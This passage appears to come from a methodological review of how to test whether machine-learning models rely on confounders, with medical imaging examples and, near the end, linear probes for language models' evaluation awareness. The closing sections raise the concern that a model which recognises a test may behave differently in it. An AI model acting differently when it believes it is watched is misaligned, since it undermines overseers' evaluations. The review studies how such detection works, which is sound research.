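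Covid-19 causes coughs, so matching on symptoms also removes real effects of the disease. Matching was right for this study because the aim was to measure what audio adds to the symptoms people can report themselves, but it would be wrong for a device that monitors people who cannot or will not report symptoms.

Comparison with a fuller checklist is the fairest measure of what audio adds. In the test set built to resemble the general population, a model given only symptoms and demographics had an AUC of 0.757. Adding the audio network's output raised it to 0.787. The gain is small but statistically clear, so the paper's title is slightly too negative. Whether the combined model would prevent more infections than the checklist depended on how common covid-19 was and on the burden of isolating people unnecessarily.

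### Holding out whole sites

Within-site testing and matching both require records of the confounder. Testing at a new site requires only data from that site, which makes it the most common check, but the result is harder to interpret.

Suppose hospital C supplied no training data and has one scanner, so that Model 3 adds its bonus to everyone there or to no one. If C's patients resemble those at A and B, Models 2 and 3 both score 0.70, and Model 3's fall from 0.84 correctly shows that its earlier score was inflated. But if the disease is milder at C, and ill patients score only 0.50 higher than healthy ones, both models score 0.64, so Model 2 loses 0.06 even though it uses no confounder.

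Model 3 can also pass the test. If C has two equally large wards, one with A's type of scanner, where 80% of patients are ill, and one with B's type, where 20% are, the model's AUC at C is again 0.84. Zech and colleagues give a realistic example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It would do well at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, but would miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

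When a dataset comes from many sites, researchers can hold out each site in turn or in groups. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues did this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), using The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Networks could identify the hospital that submitted a slide with average AUCs of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Predicting the hospital from patients' clinical characteristics gave an average AUC of only 0.623, so the networks probably relied mostly on staining, scanning and other technical differences. After standard colour normalisation, the average AUC was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

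Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 clinical and genetic features, using two kinds of cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, they divided the patients into three parts, trained on two and tested on the third, and slides from the same hospital appeared in several parts. In "preserved-site" cross-validation, they kept all slides from one hospital in the same part. Splitting by hospital can leave one part with most of the positive cases, so they used an optimisation program to choose the grouping that best balanced these cases across the parts.

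The average AUC was 0.069 lower when each hospital's data stayed together. The networks could no longer detect 20 of the 56 features they had predicted under the ordinary split. For breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, mostly remained predictable. Two genetic features of colon cancer that earlier models had predicted successfully on outside data also remained predictable, which suggests that the design does not lower performance on every feature.

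Some AUCs fell well below chance, such as 0.386 for one mutation in lung cancer. This may be because a cue learned at some hospitals predicted the opposite outcome at others, as Model 3's bonus would if the referrals switched. But some of the mutations were also rare enough that their AUCs could vary widely by luck.

Performance can drop between the two splits even without a confounder, because a network tested on new hospitals faces unfamiliar stains and may miss a real feature that it would have found on familiar slides. The analyst can check this by calculating the within-site AUC under the ordinary split. If it is near 0.50, the apparent performance came from recognising the hospital. If it is high and falls only at new hospitals, the network has learned something real that does not transfer. Howard and colleagues also warn that their design can hide a true association present at only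 one site.

They looked for more direct evidence in the slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other Chicago slides wrongly predicted African ancestry more often than networks trained without them. This would be expected if the first group had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, but only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry.

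### Whether pathology foundation models still encode the medical centre

Pathology software now often relies on foundation models, large networks trained on unlabelled slides from many hospitals. These models convert each small square of a slide, called a tile, into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers for each medical task. One might hope that training on slides from many hospitals would teach the networks to ignore which hospital a slide came from.

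*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten models on 2,000 tiles covering five types of cancer from five medical centres. Using embeddings from one model, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. In every model except Virchow2, a tile's 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space shared its centre more often than its cancer type.

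More recent models have the same problem to very different degrees. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 models on Camelyon, a collection of 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue. They could recover the centre from every model, with balanced accuracies of 0.91 to 1.00. For each tile, they also compared the distance to the nearest tiles of the same tissue type from another centre with the distance to the nearest tiles of the other tissue type from the same centre. In 13 models, the typical tile was closer to those of its own tissue type. But every model placed some tiles closer to those from the same centre, from 9% of tiles in the best model to 99% in the worst.

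As a control, Grisi and colleagues included a network trained on everyday photographs. By this measure, the centre dominated its typical tile less than it did in 11 of the 20 pathology models, although the network was also slightly worse at separating tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides can evidently make a network more sensitive to technical differences.

These results concern what a foundation model encodes, which a classifier may ignore. To test whether encoded centre differences affect classification, De Jong and colleagues classified each tile by a vote among its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that voted for the wrong cancer. If the centre did not matter, one in five of these would have come from the tile's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This shows that the centre contributes to errors in a neighbour vote, which uses every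 difference the model encodes, but a trained classifier can learn to disregard some of those differences. However, Grisi and colleagues found that trained classifiers lost less accuracy to shortcuts when built on models less dominated by the centre.

A better test of reliance is to change the laboratory or scanner while keeping the patient the same. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues did this in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026), using tumours from 2,875 people with colorectal cancer. A British laboratory had prepared and scanned one slice of each tumour. A Norwegian laboratory stained another and scanned it on five machines. The researchers trained classifiers on eight foundation models to predict whether a patient's outcome would be good or bad, then checked how often two slides from the same patient got the same prediction.

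Predictions agreed in about 80% of comparisons for classifiers built on Hibou-L, 86% for Phikon-v2 and 90 to 93% for the other six. So even with the better models, a patient would get a different prognosis in 7 to 10% of comparisons. Some of the disagreement between laboratories could reflect real differences between two slices of one tumour, but that cannot explain disagreement between scans of the same slice.

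Henriksen and colleagues then trained new classifiers with a penalty for giving different outputs to scans of the same tissue. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight models, and the predictions were about as accurate as before or better. The foundation models were unchanged and still encoded the scanner, but the classifiers relied on it much less. Similarly, *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) found that removing hospital information from the representations left disease classification accuracy largely intact.

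The size of the problem also depends on the task. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models were fairly robust to changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. Predicting whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes was more fragile. Virchow2, which had looked best in the 2025 comparison, gave matching predictions for slides from the same patient only 83% of the time. The penalty raised agreement to 97% and the AUC from 0.64 to 0.73. The gain in AUC matters because a classifier that gave every patient the same prediction would also have perfect agreement.

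## Trying the tests on models with a planted confounder

Nobody knows for certain what a real model uses, so nobody can check whether a test was right to flag it. To evaluate a detection method, researchers therefore add a confounder to the training data of some models, train others without it, and apply the method to both. They count the planted confounders the method finds (hits) and the clean models it flags (false alarms).

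Adding a confounder to the data does not guarantee that a network will use it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) checked whether their networks did. They pasted a hospital tag, drew stripes or blurred the background in one class of training images. They then added the same signal to test images that the network had put in other classes, and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had carried the signal in training. They counted a network as reliant on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

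They used these networks to test three kinds of explanation method, including saliency maps. The maps could reveal a visible tag if the analyst already suspected it, but they were much less effective at revealing blur. The maps also tended to suggest that clean networks relied on the tag. In a study with 200 participants, none of the methods helped people who had not been told about the possible signals.

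The number of models matters too. If a method flags none of 20 clean models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

### How reliance grows with the strength of the confounding

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on three tasks, with training images chosen so that the label and the confounder agreed in 95% of them. They then tested the networks on the original test set, on a balanced set in which the two were unrelated, and on a reversed set in which 95% of images had the combinations that were rare in training. The table gives the average AUC of five standard networks for each task.

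| Task | Confounder | Original | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | thin or thick strokes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Fluid around the lungs on X-rays | sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Deposits under the retina on eye scans | planted image filter | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

On the X-rays, the original and balanced sets gave the same AUC, presumably because sex and fluid were only weakly related in the original set. An analyst who compared only those two sets would have missed a confounder that pushed the AUC below chance when the association was reversed.

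The standard X-ray networks had probably learned to detect fluid about as well as the best repaired networks, but they added a large bonus for sex, as Model 3 does for hospital A. Sex points to the wrong patient as the ill one in about 90% of pairs in the reversed set and 25% in the balanced set. If the patients in both sets are equally hard to classify, the standard networks' AUCs of 0.46 on the reversed set and 0.79 on the balanced set imply an AUC of about 0.88 among patients of the same sex. The best repaired networks also scored 0.88 on the balanced set.

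Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the association in training and measured how much repairs improved the AUC on the reversed set. For the digits, repairs made little difference when the agreement was 85% or less. At 95%, most raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.10, and at 98% the best raised it by 0.25 to 0.30. For the eye scans, gains appeared at 90 to 93% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. For the X-rays, several repairs already helped at 70 to 85%. These gains measure reliance only indirectly, because a repair can also fail, but they suggest that networks may make little use of a weak confounder and rely heavily on a strong one. A method's success in finding a confounder planted at 98% is therefore little evidence that it would find one planted at 80%.

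### Where ShortKit-ML's detectors agree and conflict

In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined 20 detection methods in one software package. They tested the 13 that need only a network's embeddings, the lists of numbers it computes for each image. These methods include probes, clustering, comparisons of demographic groups one dimension at a time, fairness measures, and ways of tracking how a classifier learns.

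The synthetic embeddings were random numbers, with a few dimensions shifted between two demographic groups. The table shows how often each method flagged a shortcut in 1,000 cases with 128 dimensions. Shifts are in standard deviations. The table omits one of the 13 methods because it needs two demographic attributes at once.

| Method | No shift | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias direction, sufficient input subsets, demographic parity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
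| Comparison of single dimensions | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Geometric comparison of groups | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clustering | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Frequency analysis | – | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Equalized odds and three learning-based methods | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At least 7 of the 12 methods | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Three methods flagged every dataset and four flagged none, so requiring seven votes out of twelve amounts to requiring four of the other five. This rule gave no false alarms, but it missed every shift of 0.2. With 512 dimensions, the geometric and frequency methods also flagged every dataset without a shift, so only two more false alarms would have brought the count to seven.

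The real data came from two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and a collection of celebrity photographs, CelebA. On CheXpert, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the network, and 6 or 7 flagged age and race. Of the 10 methods that don't always flag, 3 to 5 flagged sex and 3 or 4 flagged age and race. On MIMIC-CXR, 2 or 3 of these 10 flagged sex and 2 flagged age and race. Agreement was highest on CelebA, where 7 of the 10 detected the known links between being male and traits such as heavy makeup.

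The methods disagreed most about race. Clustering flagged sex, age and race in every X-ray network, while the probe flagged sex in most of them but never age or race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race less linearly. This is possible, but Glocker and colleagues detected race in a chest X-ray network with a probe, so the probe may instead have missed it here because of the detection threshold or the small sample.

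More worryingly, the synthetic and real results conflict. The single-dimension and geometric comparisons were the most sensitive of the informative methods on synthetic data with planted shifts, but neither flagged anything on the full X-ray collections. They did not detect sex even in a MIMIC-CXR network from which a probe could identify it almost perfectly.

Agreement among these methods is also mainly evidence of encoding, not reliance, as Cajas and colleagues acknowledge.

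### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, proposed a way to connect encoding with behaviour. Instead of measuring how strongly one model encodes age, they trained many models that encode it to different degrees and checked whether their fairness changed too:

1. Train a network to predict both the diagnosis and the patient's age from the same internal features.
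2. Multiply the training signal from the age task by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less.
3. Freeze the features and train a linear model to predict age from them. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
4. Measure unfairness by how much the diagnostic true-positive and false-positive rates change with age.
5. Repeat with other factors and random seeds, then correlate the age error with unfairness across the models.

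The researchers trained 125 models, using 25 factors with five seeds each, and excluded any with a diagnostic AUC below 0.80. Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 3 years older than those without it. Models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair (correlation −0.22, p = 0.016). When the researchers removed patients from the training data to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was 0.12 and not significant.

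Among models that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the data with the wider gap. A probe alone could not have distinguished the two groups because both encoded age about equally well, though only the second had learned to use it in a way that made its errors depend on age.

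The unfairness measure quantifies how far the model violates the partial confounder null. As the two-hospital example showed, a model that responds only to the disease can violate that null if patients with the same diagnosis differ in severity. Shortcut testing can help because changing how strongly the model encodes age should not affect a violation that comes only from severity.

This reasoning assumes that the extra training task affects fairness only by changing how the model encodes age. If older patients have more severe disease, suppressing age may also suppress features that the model needs to recognise severity. On the original data, the models that encoded age least also had lower AUCs, so they had probably lost some useful information. The method also requires access to the training data, and its result describes the training procedure rather than one finished model.

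The p-values also need care because they treat the 125 models as independent observations, even though all the models share the same training and test patients. Training more models would make a p-value smaller without adding evidence from new patients.

Brown and colleagues also tested a model for skin conditions that was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. The model encoded age strongly, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation between age error and unfairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and they concluded that a shortcut was not the main cause. The correlation in the original X-ray data was −0.22, so the comparison is weak evidence that the two cases differ. In models that detect an enlarged heart, unfairness between Black and white patients did increase with how strongly the models encoded race (correlation 0.47), and some models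 were fairer than the standard one without a lower AUC.

### Checking whether a repair has worked

Planted confounders can also be used to test repairs. Müller and Berens tried oversampling the rare combinations of label and confounder, which raised the X-ray AUC on the reversed set from 0.46 to 0.84. Adding a penalty for statistical dependence between the disease and sex features gave 0.85. The two repairs produced nearly the same AUC, but a simple classifier could still identify sex from the disease features with 67% accuracy after oversampling and only 54% after the penalty.

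In this case, weakening the features' encoding of the confounder did little to reduce the model's reliance on it. For the eye scans, one repair raised a probe's accuracy at detecting the planted filter in the disease features from 84% to 96%, but it also raised the AUC on the reversed set from 0.74 to 0.93. An analyst who judged the repair by the probe would have rejected it, even though it made the model rely less on the filter.

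A higher score can be just as misleading. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confound-leakage* for feature regression, one of the repairs Spisak checked on brain scans. The regression can add information about the confounder, and through it about the label, to features that had none.

Suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded 1 or 0, is present in 51% of ill people and 49% of healthy people. In the most extreme case, the confounder is identical to the diagnosis, so the regression subtracts 0.51 from ill people's values and 0.49 from healthy people's. Ill people now have values of 0.49 or −0.51, and healthy people 0.51 or −0.49. The feature was almost useless before, but a decision tree can now diagnose everyone perfectly from these small differences. The same happens on test data, because the analyst must use each test patient's confounder value to calculate the remainder.

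Hamdan and colleagues tried this extreme case on data about bank customers. A small decision tree's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the regression. To check whether the gain came from a real signal, they repeated the test after shuffling each feature among the customers. On the shuffled data, the AUC was 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it, so the regression itself must have supplied the information. The linear models they tested showed no such gain.

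The same problem appeared in a realistic study of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which used 6,016 speech features from 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Regressing out depression alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the speech features were shuffled. A model trained on the adjusted features could therefore diagnose ADHD in people who were depressed but did not have ADHD. Spisak's partial confounder test should detect this failure, because the predictions would depend on depression among people with the same diagnosis.

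The shuffling check can miss leakage. In one simulation, the regression raised the share of variance explained from 29% to 42%, although the feature and the label were related only through the confounder. Ordinary shuffling missed the leakage because it also broke the link between the feature and the confounder, but shuffling only among cases with the same confounder value revealed it.

An unexpected improvement after feature regression is therefore a reason to investigate. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small improvement after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to leakage. An improvement alone does not prove leakage, since the regression may also have removed noise.

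A repair that completely removes one confounder can still make some predictions worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this in a linear model with several cues. Suppose evidence of disease counts for 2 points, the hospital for 3 and age for 2. An ill patient whose hospital suggests health but whose age suggests illness scores 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and the model correctly predicts illness. After a repair that removes age, the patient scores −1 and the model wrongly predicts health. If both cues suggest health, an ill patient's score rises from −3 to −1, but the prediction is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy in the worst-off group never falls when a repair covers more confounders, but accuracy in other groups can. An analyst should therefore repeat the tests for all suspected confounders after repairing one.

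### Searching for a confounder that nobody has named

Most of these tests start with a specific suspected confounder. Data alone cannot identify a confounder with certainty because, as Alavi notes, two causal processes can produce identical training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. But an analyst can list candidates from the records.

Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, rank recorded attributes by how well they predict the label and how easily a network can detect them in the input. In 25,331 images of skin lesions, the year of collection and the original image height and width ranked highest, even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions. To estimate how much relying on such attributes could hurt performance, they planted an easily detectable mark in the images, varied its association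 with the label, and reversed that association at test time. When the mark was as strongly associated with the label as the top-ranked attributes were, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark.

Testing many candidates produces false alarms. If an analyst tests 100 candidates at the 5% level and the model exploits none of them, about five will be significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. If the model instead exploits ten of the candidates and each test has 80% power, the analyst can expect eight real findings and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings would be wrong.

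The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005 here. A permutation test needs at least 1,999 shuffles to reach that threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of any. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most q × r/100, and reports the r candidates with the smallest p-values. With q = 0.10, the limits for the first four are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0024, 0.0028 and 0.006, and all later ones exceed their limits, the analyst reports three candidates. The second is included, although it exceeds its own limit, because the third is within its limit. If the tests are independent, at most 10% of findings will be false on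 average.

The analyst can also search for candidates in one half of the data and test them in the other, keeping all of a patient's images in the same half. If the search finds five candidates, the analyst tests only those five, at a threshold of 0.01 each. The second half also gives a less biased estimate of each effect, because candidates that stood out in the first half did so partly by luck.

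Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give an example of how large that luck can be in *Measurement Under Selection*. They looked for properties of test questions associated with errors by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first half of 115 questions from one benchmark, they compared questions with and without each of 34 properties. For 20 of the properties, the two error rates differed by at least 10 percentage points. Only one difference was significant before correction for multiple testing, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 in the second half.

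They also measured false alarms by shuffling the errors so that no property had a real association. Benjamini–Hochberg followed by a check on the second half gave at least one false finding in 1.4 to 1.6% of runs. Their own procedure, which compares the candidates with a pool of shuffled "decoy" properties, did so in 2.6 to 8.5%.

This caution gives the procedure low power. In simulated audits of 150 or 160 questions, it detected a planted property 80% of the time only when the property raised the error rate by about 36 points. It detected a 15-point difference in fewer than 10% of runs.

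### Why planted confounders can flatter a method

Researchers usually plant one confounder, make it strong and know what it looks like. A method designed for that kind of signal will do well, as saliency maps did with visible tags but not with blur. Spisak's simulated confounders were similarly simple. Knowing the confounder can also help with repairing a model. When Alavi gave a repair method the exact image edits that matched each benchmark's confounders, it beat group-label methods on two benchmarks. When the method had to generate its own edits, it did worse than with the exact edits but still beat standard training on five of six benchmarks.

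However, planted confounders are not always easier for a network to learn. In Müller and Berens's experiments, repairs for sex on chest X-rays helped at weaker associations than repairs for the planted filter on eye scans. Fluid on the X-rays may be harder to detect than retinal deposits on the eye scans, which would make any shortcut more useful.

A plasmode is a more realistic benchmark that keeps the structure of real data and plants only the effect under test. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) builds one for audits of how language models respond to different personas. It rebuilds real answers from group averages and random variation, then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations of traits. If no shift is planted, any effect the audit finds is a false alarm.

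If a test needs only predictions, an analyst can try it on a planted confounder with little computation. The analyst first takes a real model's scores and shuffles the hospital labels among patients with the same diagnosis, which gives a clean case. Adding a small bonus to every score at one hospital then plants a confounder. Repeating this with smaller and smaller bonuses shows how weak a confounder the test can still find in that dataset.

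## Controls for claims about what a language model represents

Researchers use probes to find out what a language model represents, such as the grammar of a sentence or whether someone is testing the model. A probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations, so it can exploit a confounder too. If every test prompt in its training data is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a chat message, a probe for "being tested" may detect only the layout. High accuracy shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label, but this may not be the concept the probe is named after.

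### Random labels for each word

Many early probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence. A probe can do this without any grammar in the activations, by identifying the word and predicting its usual tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise tags in this way. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this task only by learning each word's tag separately.

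The method resembles the whole-person shuffle that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used on voice recordings, with words in place of people.

Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
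| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence of the three that ELMo represents grammar. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain such probes at the time, did not reliably make them more selective.

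Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks do not look like natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model for the task only memorises.

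*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on the activations. This probe was the least selective in the study, with 74.5% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. Low selectivity is usually taken as a sign that the probe itself is learning the task, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is based on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags, but a representation that identifies each word already contains most of the information needed to learn them.

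### Random labels for a suspected confounder

An analyst can adapt a control task to any recorded confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) did this for position in a chain of reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas had two language models reason step by step and saved the internal state at each token. They then copied each state into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Linear probes learned to predict this outcome from the state alone.

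States early in the chain succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained two kinds of control probe. For one, they gave all states at the same position the same random label. For the other, they shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position and refitted the probe.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels, 0.615 with a random label for each position, and 0.552 with labels shuffled within positions. The probe trained on real labels also beat the within-position control in all 25 tasks for both models, though by only 0.04 in one task where it barely beat chance. Position therefore explains little of the result.

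The controls do not rule out question difficulty as a confounder. Copied states from an easy question may succeed at most positions. A probe that detects easy questions would beat the within-position control, because that shuffle breaks the link between a question and its success rate. Calculating the AUC within each question would show whether the probe can also distinguish successful from unsuccessful states for the same question.

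### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Several studies have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages and taken the probes' accuracy as evidence of this ability. But the two kinds of text differ in layout as well as purpose.

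Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or casual):

- **Evaluation, benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks.
- **Evaluation, casual format:** the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.
- **Deployment, casual format:** the first message that users sent in conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot logs.
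- **Deployment, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. The training data for the standard probe included only benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, as in earlier studies, while the crossed probe was trained on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

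| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT messages | Rewritten ShareGPT messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

With the four groups weighted equally, the standard probe is right 51% of the time and the crossed probe 98%. Format and context coincide perfectly in the standard training data, so the new prompts were necessary to separate them, which no restricted shuffle could have done.

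Several checks support the conclusion that the standard probe detects layout. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the ordinary ShareGPT messages, so the probe cannot have learned to use length. Rewriting ShareGPT messages in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on the probe. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially included answers by mistake. Before Devbunova removed these, the probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. The result was nearly the same at every layer reported.

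But the labels record where a prompt came from, not what a reader could infer from it. A person given a four-option question with no other context would probably also think it was a test. The 94.5% therefore shows that the probe follows format, but not that the model fails to recognise tests, since it may recognise them by their format.

The MuTual result is weaker evidence. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes this group as an approximation. An opening line without the question that followed it does not test anything, so the standard probe was arguably right to classify none of these lines as evaluation.

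### Format and source

The crossed probe's 100% on MuTual is suspicious for the same reason. It is unclear what in an isolated line of dialogue could show that it was part of an evaluation, but the line could easily show that it came from MuTual. All the deployment prompts, in both formats, came from ShareGPT, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. The crossed design removed format as a shortcut, but a prompt's source still perfectly predicted its label. Devbunova tested the crossed probe on a random fifth of the same data, so a probe that had learned each dataset's typical topics would have scored just as well.

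Prompts from one dataset form a block, like recordings from one person, so adding more prompts from the same datasets does not lower the smallest possible p-value. Five datasets supplied the prompts, and only one was labelled deployment. If an analyst moves the labels between whole datasets, there are five possible arrangements, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.20. With four evaluation datasets and four deployment datasets, there would be 70 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.014.

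A held-out-source test would train the probe on some datasets and test it on evaluation and deployment prompts from others, with both formats in each class. The probe should still succeed if it has learned a general difference between evaluation and deployment, but fall to chance if it has learned only to recognise its training datasets.

Devbunova ran a partial version with 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both probes classified all of them as deployment. This rules out the simplest version of the source explanation, that the crossed probe classifies everything outside ShareGPT as evaluation. However, the crossed probe also misclassified every prompt from the only evaluation datasets that were not in its training data. These prompts mostly look like requests from malicious users, though, so the model itself may not recognise them as tests.

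Other probes have also been unreliable on held-out sources. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts failed to generalise to new datasets, although earlier studies had reported nearly perfect results on familiar ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, compared with 0.01 across the parts of an ordinary random split.

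Part of that variation comes from the measure, because only seven of the 29 datasets contained both classes. In a dataset with one class, a small shift in all the scores can turn most answers from right to wrong. Probes can also perform well on held-out datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), probes for prompt attacks still had an AUC of 0.912 on them.

### Two follow-up studies

Both follow-ups to Devbunova's work built their probes from matched pairs of prompts unrelated to the test datasets, so the probes could not have learned to recognise the sources.

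*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on Devbunova's crossed prompts, using ten versions of Google's Gemma models. The AUC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, and between 0.46 and 0.60 when averaged over all layers. This is the closest anyone has come to testing with both unfamiliar sources and crossed formats, and the signal is far weaker than the crossed probe's 98% accuracy suggested.

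Even the best-layer figures are biased upward, because each is the highest of 25 or more results on the same test prompts. An analyst could correct for this by using separate data to choose the layer, or by comparing the result with the best-layer results of many random probes.

Nayan and colleagues also asked 37 open models directly whether prompts came from an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491 on the crossed prompts, where no model exceeded 0.622. The models' performance on the ordinary transcripts may therefore have depended mostly on format.

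They nevertheless conclude that the models have an internal representation of evaluation that does not depend on format. Their main evidence is a probe trained on questions that ask whether a model is under its developer's oversight. Rewriting the questions lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own answers from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher.

But these rewrites added the same text to the beginning or end of every question, so any difference in wording or layout between the two classes would remain, and a probe that used it would also have kept its accuracy. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the two classes' average activations, stayed near chance on the same questions.

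Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "real user" or "AI evaluator". At each layer, they averaged the difference in activations within pairs to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They tested the probe in six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, using messages from real chats in WildChat and prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

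A control that replaced the probe with random directions gave AUCs close to 0.5 at every layer, with little variation between ten repeats. The low variation suggests that random directions did not separate the prompts well. An average of 0.5 would not be enough to show this, because reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2, so random directions would average 0.5 even if most of them separated the prompts well.

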